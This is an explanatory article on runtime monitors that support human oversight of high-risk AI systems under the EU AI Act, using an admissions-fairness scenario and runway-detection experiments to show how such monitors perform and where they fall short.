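# Runtime monitoring of high-risk AI systems for human oversight: design and limits

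## What runtime monitors do and what human oversight requires

A runtime monitor is a program that observes an AI system during use and assesses its inputs, internal states or outputs. If the assessment is unfavourable, the monitor raises a flag to signal that a person should examine the corresponding output. This person, the reviewer, decides whether the output should stand.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, calls AI systems high-risk when their use can endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. The Act requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively. Many of them produce results faster than anyone can read them, so a monitor is meant to narrow down where the reviewer has to look.

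In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor a system and to intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that measure, even excellent flags from a monitor achieve nothing if no one acts on them. They also warn of a worse case, in which the organisation makes someone responsible for preventing harm without giving that person the means to do so, while everyone else wrongly believes a control is in place.

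### The parts of the arrangement

Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) describe a hypothetical large university that automatically scores applicants to its computer science PhD programme. The scoring system estimates how successful each applicant would be as a student, based on their last institution's position in an official subject ranking, their most recent grade point average, and their result in a standardised subject test. An employee, Unica, is responsible for spotting flawed scores, especially unfair ones. She rejects everyone whose score falls below a fixed threshold, unless she finds something wrong with the scoring.

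Spending five minutes on each of the 4,096 applicants would take Unica about 340 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work. The university would then gain little from automating the scoring, so she gets a monitor.

The system turns an applicant's three facts into a score. The monitor receives the same facts and the score and, in the design of Biewer and colleagues, compares the applicant with similar, invented applicants to check whether the system would have scored them very differently. Unica then receives the original score, a number for how fair that score is, and the invented applicant who best shows the discrepancy, along with the score that applicant would have received. The monitor flags the original score if the fairness number is negative.

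In the scenario, the monitor flags three people. Alexa has a low score and faces rejection. Her invented counterpart differs only in having a degree from the institution ranked one place below hers, yet scores well above the threshold. Unica looks into both institutions and finds that most students at Alexa's are people of colour, unlike at the other. John has an average score, while his counterpart scores far lower. Unica opens his file, finds a notorious online university, a grade point average of 1.8 and a test result of 13%, and rejects him. Eugene has a top score, while his counterpart has an average one. Unica suspects that the system overrated him but changes nothing, because he would have stayed in the running either way.

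In Alexa's case, neither the system's inputs nor the monitor's data included race. The monitor supplied a pair of institutions and a suspicious gap between two scores, but Unica had to do research outside the software to discover the possible racial discrimination.

After the reviewer's judgement comes the intervention. It can be as small as overriding one score. Biewer and colleagues also describe larger ones: if Unica finds many violations, or a worrying pattern in a few, she should see to it that the university stops using the system until someone has established the cause, and the university might then withdraw it altogether or stop using it for a particular group of applicants. Findings should also go back to the developers. The last part is the log, a record of inputs, scores, verdicts and what the reviewer did about them. The admissions scenario doesn't dwell on it, but without a log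 nobody could find out a year later which flags were right. (The AI Act has its own duties on record-keeping and on monitoring after a system reaches the market.)

Gaube and colleagues sort these parts into two layers. The task layer contains the AI system, the people who work with it and the organisation around them. The oversight layer contains the overseers, their own organisation and any technology that helps them. Information flows from the task layer to the oversight layer, and interventions flow back. In their medical example, emergency clinicians use a tool that highlights suspected bleeding in CT scans of the head. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for drift, meaning a change over time in the inputs or in how they relate to the right answers. The framework requires people in the oversight layer, but the technology there is optional.

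### Four outcomes and three rates

An output is either acceptable or flawed, and the monitor either flags it or lets it pass, which gives four possible outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of the 4,096 scores are flawed and that a monitor flags 100 scores, including 30 of the flawed ones.

| | Score is flawed | Score is acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags it | Caught error: 30 | False alarm: 70 | 100 |
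| Monitor does not flag it | Miss: 10 | Correct pass: 3,986 | 3,996 |
| Total | 40 | 4,056 | 4,096 |

The base rate is the share of all outputs that are bad, here 40 out of 4,096, or about 1%. Sensitivity is the share of bad outputs that the monitor flags, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are bad, here 30 out of 100, or 30%.

An applicant with a flawed score has reason to care about sensitivity. Unica will mostly notice precision, because she has to read 70 files in which nothing is wrong. She can also work out precision from her own findings, if her judgements are right. Sensitivity is harder to work out because it depends on the 10 misses, which are among 3,996 files that no one has opened. Similarly, in the original scenario, Unica found something odd behind each of her three flags, but she learned nothing from this about the other 4,093 applicants.

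All of these figures depend on what the university counts as a bad output. If a wrong score counts, the monitor caught an error when it flagged Eugene, and all three flags were correct. If only a wrong decision about an applicant counts, his flag was a false alarm and precision drops to two out of three, even though the monitor and the applicants are the same.

"Caught error" also describes only what the monitor did. Unica might glance at Alexa's file, trust the score and reject her anyway, and the table would look the same.

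### Before, during and after use

Organisations also test AI systems before release and audit them afterwards, so it is fair to ask what a runtime monitor adds.

The first half of the same paper by Biewer and colleagues covers the diesel emissions scandal, which illustrates what testing can miss. For more than ten years, carmakers sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and switched off the exhaust cleaning outside it. They could do this because approval depended on a single test procedure, which specified the car's speed at each moment. Testing of admissions software can leave a similar gap even when nobody cheats, because developers test it on the applicants they have or can imagine, and next year's applicants may be different.

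A runtime monitor checks actual cases while there is still time to act on the result. Biewer and colleagues consider this timing essential because Unica has to decide about each applicant soon after the score arrives. The monitor also has a smaller task, since it only has to examine the people who applied. Showing that a system is fair in general would require comparing every possible applicant with every other, including combinations of grades and institutions that no real person has.

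Monitoring single decisions as they happen misses faults that show up only in aggregate, such as a system being slightly too hard on one group across thousands of decisions, none of which looks wrong by itself. To find these faults, someone has to examine the records over weeks or months. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the system performs over many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. An audit of last year's admissions can change the system for next year, but it comes too late for Alexa.

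The boundary between these phases also differs for the provider and the deployer. Under the AI Act, the provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own work. The university is the deployer, and also the provider if it built the scoring system itself. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) points out that the deployer has its own cycle of setting up, using and inspecting the system, all of which falls within the period when the provider's product is in operation. So when Unica's university carries out a review after the admissions round, the system is still running from the provider's point of view.

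### Being part of a decision and correcting it

Baum and Laux argue that the common phrase "human in the loop" covers far too much. It can mean an annotator whom a learning system repeatedly queries for labels, or a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. They instead ask a causal question about what happens if the person does nothing.

A person's involvement is constitutive if no decision can come out without them. Baum and Laux keep the name "human-in-the-loop" for this case and compare the person to a gate. Someone whose signature is compulsory is a gate, even if they sign routinely. Involvement is corrective if the decision comes out anyway but the person could have prevented or changed it. Baum and Laux call this "human-on-the-loop" and compare the person to a switch. A scale of automation published in 2000 puts the two cases at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer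 acts if a human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a human vetoes in time. On that scale the difference is one small step towards automation, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind. This seems right, because if the reviewer doesn't respond, the computer still acts at level 6 but not at level 5.

Corrective involvement can happen at different times. In the synchronous mode, the person can step in before an output takes effect, however long the output is delayed. If the university holds back all 4,096 scores for a month while Unica works through them, her oversight is still synchronous. In the asynchronous mode, the person reviews logs afterwards and can only influence later decisions. In the anticipatory mode, the person sets limits in advance and revises them based on experience. A car's emergency braking is too fast for anyone to correct as it happens, but someone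 can adjust how readily it triggers.

Unica's role depends on the process. She is a switch for the scoring, because the software produces scores whether or not she is at work, and a gate for the rejections, because none go out without her. Biewer and colleagues call her a "human overseer in the loop", which combines two roles that the later definitions separate. If the university let the software send rejection letters every night unless she stopped them, she would be a switch for both processes, and a case the monitor missed would become a rejection that no human had reviewed.

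Suppose Unica keeps her power to reject, but opens only the files the monitor flags and signs the rest in bulk. Every rejection still formally needs her approval, but she exercises judgement on only three applicants, and the system decides for everyone else.

This is why Baum and Laux do not count every human in the process as an overseer. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, can consciously monitor the system and intervene, and does so to reduce the risks from the AI substantially. A person who clicks "approve" on everything does not meet this definition. They admit that "substantially" is hard to pin down, because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough". They also see a conflict when one person holds both roles, as Unica does, since someone who helps to run a process may lose the distance needed to criticise it. They suggest adding a second, independent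 overseer at a higher level and using tools that show where the operator disagrees with an independent benchmark.

### Two legal rules about human involvement

EU law contains versions of both the gate and the switch. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affect people. Baum and Laux read this as, on its face, requiring a gate, meaning that a human must be part of the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively, which in their terms calls for a switch and a person able to use it. They conclude that a well-run corrective arrangement under Article 14 may protect people better than the presence of a human under Article 22, because someone who approves decisions without examining them could satisfy Article 22's wording.

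That argument is about wording, which courts can go beyond. In *SCHUFA*, which Baum and Laux cite, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. If the same reasoning applied to admissions, the university's scoring system might already have made a "decision" before Unica saw anything. Baum and Laux leave open when a score counts as a decision.

Article 22 may also change, because the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a package known as the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objected that the amendments would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A later compromise draft from the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

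### What makes a system high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first concerns product safety. It applies when the system is a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product, and an independent third party must assess the product before it goes on sale. A 2026 amendment, included in the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, narrowed this category. A function that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

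The other way a system can qualify as high-risk is through the list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and emergency dispatch, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

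Admissions software is on the high-risk list, under point 3(a). The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page classifies a system as high-risk if it evaluates applications, transcripts and test scores to determine who is eligible, and exempts one that merely indexes or translates the files. The system in the scenario predicts each applicant's success from personal data, which looks a lot like profiling, and applicants below the threshold are rejected unless Unica objects. This weakens any argument by the university that the system only does preparatory work for her. The Commission's examples come from guidelines that were still a draft in the summer of 2026, with a public consultation until 23 July. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that under the same draft a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who is unable to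 overturn its output.

### What Article 14 demands, and from when

The full text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Paragraph 1 requires providers to build high-risk systems, including suitable interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights during intended use or foreseeable misuse, especially risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied.

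Under paragraph 3, the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A monitor like Unica's could be either kind of measure.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system, as delivered, must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking it oneself. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, to decide not to use the system at all, and to halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

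The article does not require a runtime monitor, but one employee could hardly look for anomalies among 4,096 scores without some software of this kind. The paragraph also lists what people must be able to do, which does not ensure that they do it. Article 26 separately requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. Bauer, a compliance consultant, observes that a regulator can check whether someone received the assignment and the training, but can hardly check whether that person would catch and overturn a bad output.

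Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate. In Baum and Laux's terms, this paragraph requires two gates, so Article 14 isn't purely about corrective involvement, even if the rest of it mostly is.

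Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. The rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a separate amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that technical standards and national supervisory structures were late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III, which includes admissions, hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The latest update of the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025) records that by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

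Comparable duties exist outside the EU, though they are often narrower or weaker. Biewer and colleagues mention a Washington State law that covers facial recognition. They also cite UNESCO among the institutions that call for human oversight of AI, but its recommendation does not bind states.

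## Monitors that detect when a model is outside its competence

The monitor in the admissions example looks for unfair scores. Many other monitors address the more basic worry that the model may be working on a case it cannot handle. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built three such monitors for a program that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft.

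The program can fail for different reasons. The aircraft may have left the operating domain, the conditions the system was designed for. The picture may be an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the pictures in the training data. Or the model may put the runway in the wrong place in an ordinary picture. Each problem needs its own kind of monitor, because the evidence for the first is in the flight data, for the second in the picture, and for the third in the model's own calculations. In the experiment, when a monitor is triggered, it rejects the output. With human oversight, it would flag the output for the reviewer instead, and the rates would be calculated the same way.

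### Range checks on the operating domain

A monitor for the operating domain compares each measurement of the system's circumstances with a permitted range. Torens and Gupta (2025) list altitude, lighting, weather, hours of operation and a geofence (a permitted area on the map) as things a monitor could check in aviation. Ordinary business software uses the same kind of check. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) gives the example of requiring a customer's age to be between 0 and 120.

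For the runway program, the ranges describe a cone of space in front of the runway and limit how far the aircraft may tilt. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and no more than 4 degrees to either side. Roll and yaw must stay within 10 degrees of zero, and pitch between −8 and 0 degrees. If an aircraft is 1.5 nautical miles out and descending at 3 degrees, but is 5 degrees to the left, it exceeds the 4-degree limit, so the monitor rejects the picture before the model processes it.

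An engineer can read such rules and verify that the software applies them, which is hard to do with a neural network. But the rules cover only conditions that someone thought to write down and that a sensor can measure. The operating domain in the experiment also required clear daylight, good weather, distinctive runway markings and an unobstructed view. The monitor checked only the cone, because the dataset held no information on weather or lighting. An aircraft in thick fog would therefore pass if it was correctly lined up. Such rules also miss values that are wrong but possible, such as an age of 45 entered for a 54-year-old customer.

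The training data may not match the operating domain either. Of the 12,212 training pictures, 7,868 (about 64%) lay inside the cone. Dario and colleagues removed the rest so that the model learned only from the conditions it was supposed to work in.

### Checks for unfamiliar inputs

Errors are hard to count while a model is running because the correct answers usually don't arrive with the inputs. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, describes tracking changes in the inputs as a common substitute. The reasoning is that models tend to do well on inputs like their training data and worse on others.

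One simple check of this kind uses brightness. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) developed the original method with future air taxis in mind, and Dario and colleagues adapted it. A program computes the brightness of every training picture and fits a beta distribution to the results, because this type of curve suits quantities between 0 and 1. It then sets limits that exclude the ends of the curve, for example the darkest 1% and the brightest 1%. If the limits were 0.25 and 0.70 (invented figures), the monitor would flag a new picture with a brightness of 0.74.

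The version in the experiment does the same for colour saturation, the amount of edges and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are). It flags a picture if any one property is outside its range, so false alarms add up. With four properties and 1% cut off at each end, it would flag up to 8% of pictures even if they were exactly like the training set.

These properties describe how a picture looks and reveal little about what is in it. For example, a lorry parked on the runway barely changes the average brightness. Researchers call a change in appearance a covariate shift and a new kind of content a semantic shift. Detecting a semantic shift requires a method that can interpret the picture.

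A monitor that models the probability of the whole input and flags whatever is improbable can confuse rare familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs cluster around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Among familiar inputs, −2 and 2 are equally improbable. Yet 2 is a typical unfamiliar input, while −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar as unfamiliar, if both groups are equally common. A monitor should therefore flag 2 and accept −2, but to do that it needs the probability of the input under both groups, and usually nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

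### Why unfamiliar does not mean wrong

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treated errors and unfamiliar inputs as two detection tasks. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) went further, arguing that even a perfect test of unfamiliarity would be the wrong tool for finding errors, because unfamiliarity is only a stand-in for error, and often a poor one. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which the model is correct, or {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where f(x) is the model's answer to input x and Ω(x) is the right answer.

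A monitor that rejects unfamiliar pictures raises a false alarm when the model would have classified a strange picture correctly, and it misses the error when the model misclassifies a picture much like those in its training data. It can also be unclear which pictures count as unfamiliar. When Guérin and colleagues brightened pictures of animals and vehicles by factors of 2, 3 and 4, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% respectively, but it isn't obvious at which factor the pictures became unfamiliar. It is much easier to tell whether an answer is wrong, at least in a test where the right answers are available.

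In their main experiment, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect unfamiliarity detector, which rejected every unfamiliar picture and accepted every familiar one. They could do this because they knew where each picture came from. They used three collections of small pictures as familiar data and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of these sets contained new classes, three had changes in brightness, blur or pixelation, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are slight alterations designed to fool a network. With two network designs, this made 54 scenarios. They then measured how many of the network's errors the detector rejected.

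In the 18 scenarios with new classes, the detector's median sensitivity to errors was below 0.93. All its rejections there were justified, because a network cannot give the right label for a class it doesn't have. But in most of these scenarios, more than 7% of the errors were on familiar pictures, and the detector accepted them. Its sensitivity was lower still for altered pictures and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

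Results like these depend on the proportion of unfamiliar inputs. If a network is wrong on 5% of 10,000 familiar pictures and on all of 10,000 pictures of new classes, a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs rejects 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. With only 100 pictures of new classes, it rejects 100 of 600 errors, or 17%. In a workplace where most cases are routine, such a monitor would miss most errors even if it always distinguished familiar from unfamiliar inputs correctly.

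The choice of test also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six published monitors and found that the one most sensitive to errors was not the most sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) similarly argued in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that researchers who say they want to detect a classifier's failures often test their detectors on a separate label for outliers.

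### Confidence scores

To detect likely errors, a monitor can look at what the model itself computes. A classifier produces a raw number, called a logit, for each class it can choose. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to zₖ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

The maximum-softmax score is the largest of these numbers. The monitor flags the output if the score is below a threshold, whose choice is a problem of its own, with methods such as conformal prediction to help. (Generated text needs other measures of uncertainty, because many different wordings can be right.)

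The score can be high for a wrong answer, even though it looks like a probability of being right. One reason is that the scores must add up to 1 across the available classes. A classifier for cats and dogs has to divide the full 1 between cat and dog even when the picture shows an aeroplane. If some shape in that picture resembles a feature that separates cats from dogs, one logit will be much higher than the other. The exponential function then exaggerates the gap, so logits of 3 and 0 give a score of 95%, and logits of 6 and 0 give 99.8%.

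Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a more general result for ReLU networks, a very common type. These networks are piecewise linear, so as an input is scaled up, the network eventually behaves like a single linear function and the gaps between the logits keep growing. For almost any starting input, the score of some class gets arbitrarily close to 100%. The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. It is more relevant to fields like income on a loan application, where a misplaced decimal point could produce a huge number and a very confident answer. A plain range check would stop that input. The network itself can also be modified, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023)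 proves that adding a suitable extra class prevents such unlimited confidence.

Hendrycks and Gimpel, who proposed the maximum-softmax score as a baseline for monitors, found that it can be misleading. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average score of 91%. Another network, which sorted pictures into ten classes, had an average score of 80% on those it misclassified. But a randomly chosen correct answer from that network outscored a randomly chosen wrong one about 93% of the time. The score is useful for deciding which outputs to check first, but a reviewer who reads "80%" as an 80% chance of being right will often be mistaken.

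### A box around internal features

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called features. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) presents a monitor based on the assumption that inputs of the same class produce similar features in the layers near the output. The monitor flags an answer if the features for the new input fall outside the usual range for the class the network has chosen.

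They illustrate the method with a layer that has only two features. Five correctly classified training inputs of one class give the pairs (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). The smallest and largest values of each feature form a box that runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first feature and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. If the network assigns a new input with features (0.03, 0.35) to this class, the monitor accepts the answer because the input lies inside the box. If the features are (0.20, 0.35), the input lies outside the box and the monitor flags the answer.

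Any point outside the box is outside the range of the training examples, but the box can also contain points unlike any of them. The corner at (0.04, 0.39) counts as normal even though no training input had high values for both features at once. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) also notes that one large box can enclose unfamiliar inputs that two smaller ones would leave out. Henzinger and colleagues therefore cluster the training examples and draw a box around each cluster.

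Building the boxes from correct predictions only also helps. A network in the study by Guérin and colleagues misclassified just 127 of its 50,000 training pictures, but a few outliers can stretch a box a long way. Leaving out misclassified pictures takes almost no extra effort, and it raised the monitor's average sensitivity to errors slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77 over the 54 scenarios, while precision stayed at about 0.68.

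Monitors that draw boxes around a network's familiar internal features cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs whose features overlap with familiar ones, however the boxes are drawn. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped heavily. A detector that measured distances between features ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar picture only 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Monitors that use confidence scores have a similar problem. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, they also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 networks.

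*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which compares 21 detection methods on 56 models, is more favourable to these detectors. When the method suited the model, they could distinguish unfamiliar pictures even from familiar ones that the model had misclassified, so they do more than find errors. Other pairings performed close to chance, so a deployer can't assume that a method with good published results will work on its own model.

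The European aviation safety agency, EASA, asks in its machine learning guidance for monitoring of a model's internal representation as well as its inputs and outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) tries to meet this requirement by breaking down the features of another runway model into 512 components. The monitor checks whether 34 of them are active, and it ranked a picture with a runway above one without a runway 96% of the time. The paper calls pictures that lack the necessary components "out of model scope", whereas Guérin's definition depends on whether the model's output is correct. The pictures without a runway were crops that deliberately left it out, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would detect a runway in the wrong place.

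### Disagreement and inconsistency

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same task. The monitor measures how much their outputs disagree, which a single score cannot show. For example, if one network gives a scan a 90% probability of showing a tumour and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%. The average would also be 50% if both networks gave 50%, but then both outputs would indicate that the scan is ambiguous.

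Information theory separates the two. The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the individual predictions plus a term for disagreement. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit in both cases. When the networks contradict each other, each individual prediction has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of disagreement. When both give 50%, each has an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero.

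Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that needs less computation, runs one network many times with random parts switched off and compares the answers. Neither method catches an error that all the networks or all the runs share. Li and colleagues add that disagreement shrinks as the amount of training data grows, even though unfamiliar inputs stay just as unfamiliar. The plain softmax score did best overall in the large comparison by Jaeger and colleagues, which included dropout with 50 runs per picture and several specially trained detectors.

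Consistency checks test whether a model's outputs make sense together. A monitor for the runway program could compare its outputs for successive pictures and flag a runway that jumps to the other side or briefly disappears. It could also flag a rectangle with an impossible shape. Such checks require knowledge of the task, and they miss an error that stays the same from one picture to the next.

### Three monitors on one runway detector

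Dario and colleagues trained a small detection model on 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways, then tested it on 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 other runways. The model draws a rectangle around each runway it detects. They counted a rectangle as correct only if its overlap with the true one was at least 70% of the total area the two covered, a stricter threshold than the more common 50%. They counted a picture as an error if the model missed a runway or drew a spurious rectangle. By this standard, the model was wrong on 20.2% of the pictures, or about 447.

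They then added the cone check, the check of four image properties, and a box monitor for the model's logits. They measured the results with three metrics:

- Safety gain is the share of pictures on which the model was wrong and the monitor rejected the output.
- Residual hazard is the share on which the model was wrong and the monitor accepted the output.
- Availability cost is the share on which the model was right and the monitor rejected the output.

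All three are shares of the full set of 2,212 pictures, so safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate. Sensitivity is the safety gain divided by that error rate, and precision is the safety gain divided by the share of all pictures that the monitor rejected. The last two columns of the table are calculated this way from the published figures.

| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Sensitivity | Precision |
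|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – | – |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 23% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 20% | 21% |
| Feature box | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 48% | 24% |

With all three monitors, 10.5% of the pictures still had an undetected error. The monitors rejected 40.8% of all pictures (9.7% on which the model was wrong and 31.1% on which it was right). So about 24% of the rejections caught real errors, and the system lost about 39% of its correct answers.

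The monitors caught 48% of the errors, but rejecting the same share of pictures (40.8%) at random would have caught about 41%. The cone check rejected 20.5% of the pictures and caught 23% of the errors. The image-property check rejected 19.1% and caught 20%, which is hardly better than chance on these undamaged pictures. Only the feature box was clearly better than chance, rejecting 10.6% of the pictures and catching 20% of the errors.

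The error rate among the accepted pictures matters most to anyone who relies on the output. It was 20.2% without monitors, 18.1% with the box alone and 17.7% with all three. The other two monitors removed another 30% of the pictures but lowered the error rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

Dario and colleagues call the monitors complementary because combining them yields nearly the sum of their separate gains. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because filters that reject pictures independently of one another also overlap very little. Three such filters with the sensitivities in the table would together catch about 51% of the errors.

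Some of the loss of availability is deliberate. The designers intended the model to work only inside the cone, so rejecting a picture taken outside it follows the rules even if the model is right. Such pictures made up a fifth of this test set, and an aircraft on a normal approach would presumably produce a smaller share. Dario and colleagues still conclude that these monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

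### The same monitors on damaged pictures

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the test pictures with extra brightness, defocus blur, frosted-glass blur, fog or random noise, each at three strengths. The flight data stayed the same, so the cone check could not detect the changes, and they tested only the other two monitors. The table shows some of the results as shares of the model's wrong and right answers.

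| Pictures | Model wrong | Image check: wrong answers rejected | Image check: right answers rejected | Feature box: wrong answers rejected | Feature box: right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Strong fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Strong brightness | 61% | 100% | 100% | 34% | 25% |
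| Strong defocus blur | 62% | 100% | 100% | 21% | 40% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

The image-property check rejected every picture with strong brightness, defocus blur or noise. This removed all the errors but also all the correct answers, and the model was still right on 38% of the pictures with strong defocus blur. In strong fog, the model was right on 71% of the pictures, yet the check rejected nearly all of them. Dario and colleagues accept this loss of correct answers because such conditions are rare. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the model's error rate, but the check missed most of the errors, apparently because the blur left the four properties within their normal ranges.

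The feature box became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Under strong noise it rejected 46% of the right answers and only 6% of the wrong ones, so a rejected answer was more likely to be right than an accepted one. Dario and colleagues attribute this to the monitor's dependence on the same model that the damage disturbs. Another possible cause is that the monitor examines only the runways the model reports. If noise prevents the model from finding any runway, the monitor has no features to compare with the box.

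### Which monitor should run first

Dario and colleagues run the cone check first, then the image-property check, then the model itself, and finally the feature box. The first two checks don't need the model's output, so they can reject a picture before the model runs. They also remove pictures for which the feature box is unreliable, because the box's limits come from undamaged pictures inside the cone and the second experiment shows that it can perform badly on others.

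Larger tests give some support to this division of labour. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accepted an answer only if it passed separate thresholds on two scores, one for how familiar the input was and one for how likely the answer was to be right. The pair worked better than a single score when the unfamiliar pictures were very different from the training data. When they were similar, the familiarity score added little. The comparison also favours the pair somewhat, because it uses the two thresholds that work best on the test pictures, while a deployer has to set them in advance.

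The order of the three monitors affects which one rejects a picture first, and so which reason appears in the log. It doesn't affect the total number of rejections, since a picture has to pass all three. A reviewer can compare "5 degrees too far left" with the instruments, and "too bright" is a reason to check the camera, but "unusual internal features" could mean almost anything. If the feature box ran first, a dirty lens might be logged as a fault in the model, and the developers could spend weeks retraining the model when the lens only needed cleaning.

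## A monitor that compares each person with similar hypothetical people

Dario and colleagues could count their runway detector's errors because they knew where every runway was. A university can't check an admissions score this way, because it learns how admitted students perform only years later and never learns how rejected applicants would have done. But it can immediately check whether the scoring system treats similar applicants alike. The monitor in the admissions scenario does this by inventing applicants who resemble the real one and having the system score them too.

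### Similar people, similar results

Researchers call this standard individual fairness. Dwork and colleagues defined it mathematically in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), the idea came from a worry that equal results for groups can hide unfair results for individuals. For example, a bank could approve 40% of applicants in each of two groups, but pick the most creditworthy in one group and choose at random in the other.

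The condition requires a distance d(x, y) between any two people x and y, which is 0 if they are alike in everything that matters for the task and at most 1. The system M may decide partly by chance, so it gives each person a probability for each possible outcome. The condition limits how much these probabilities may differ:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

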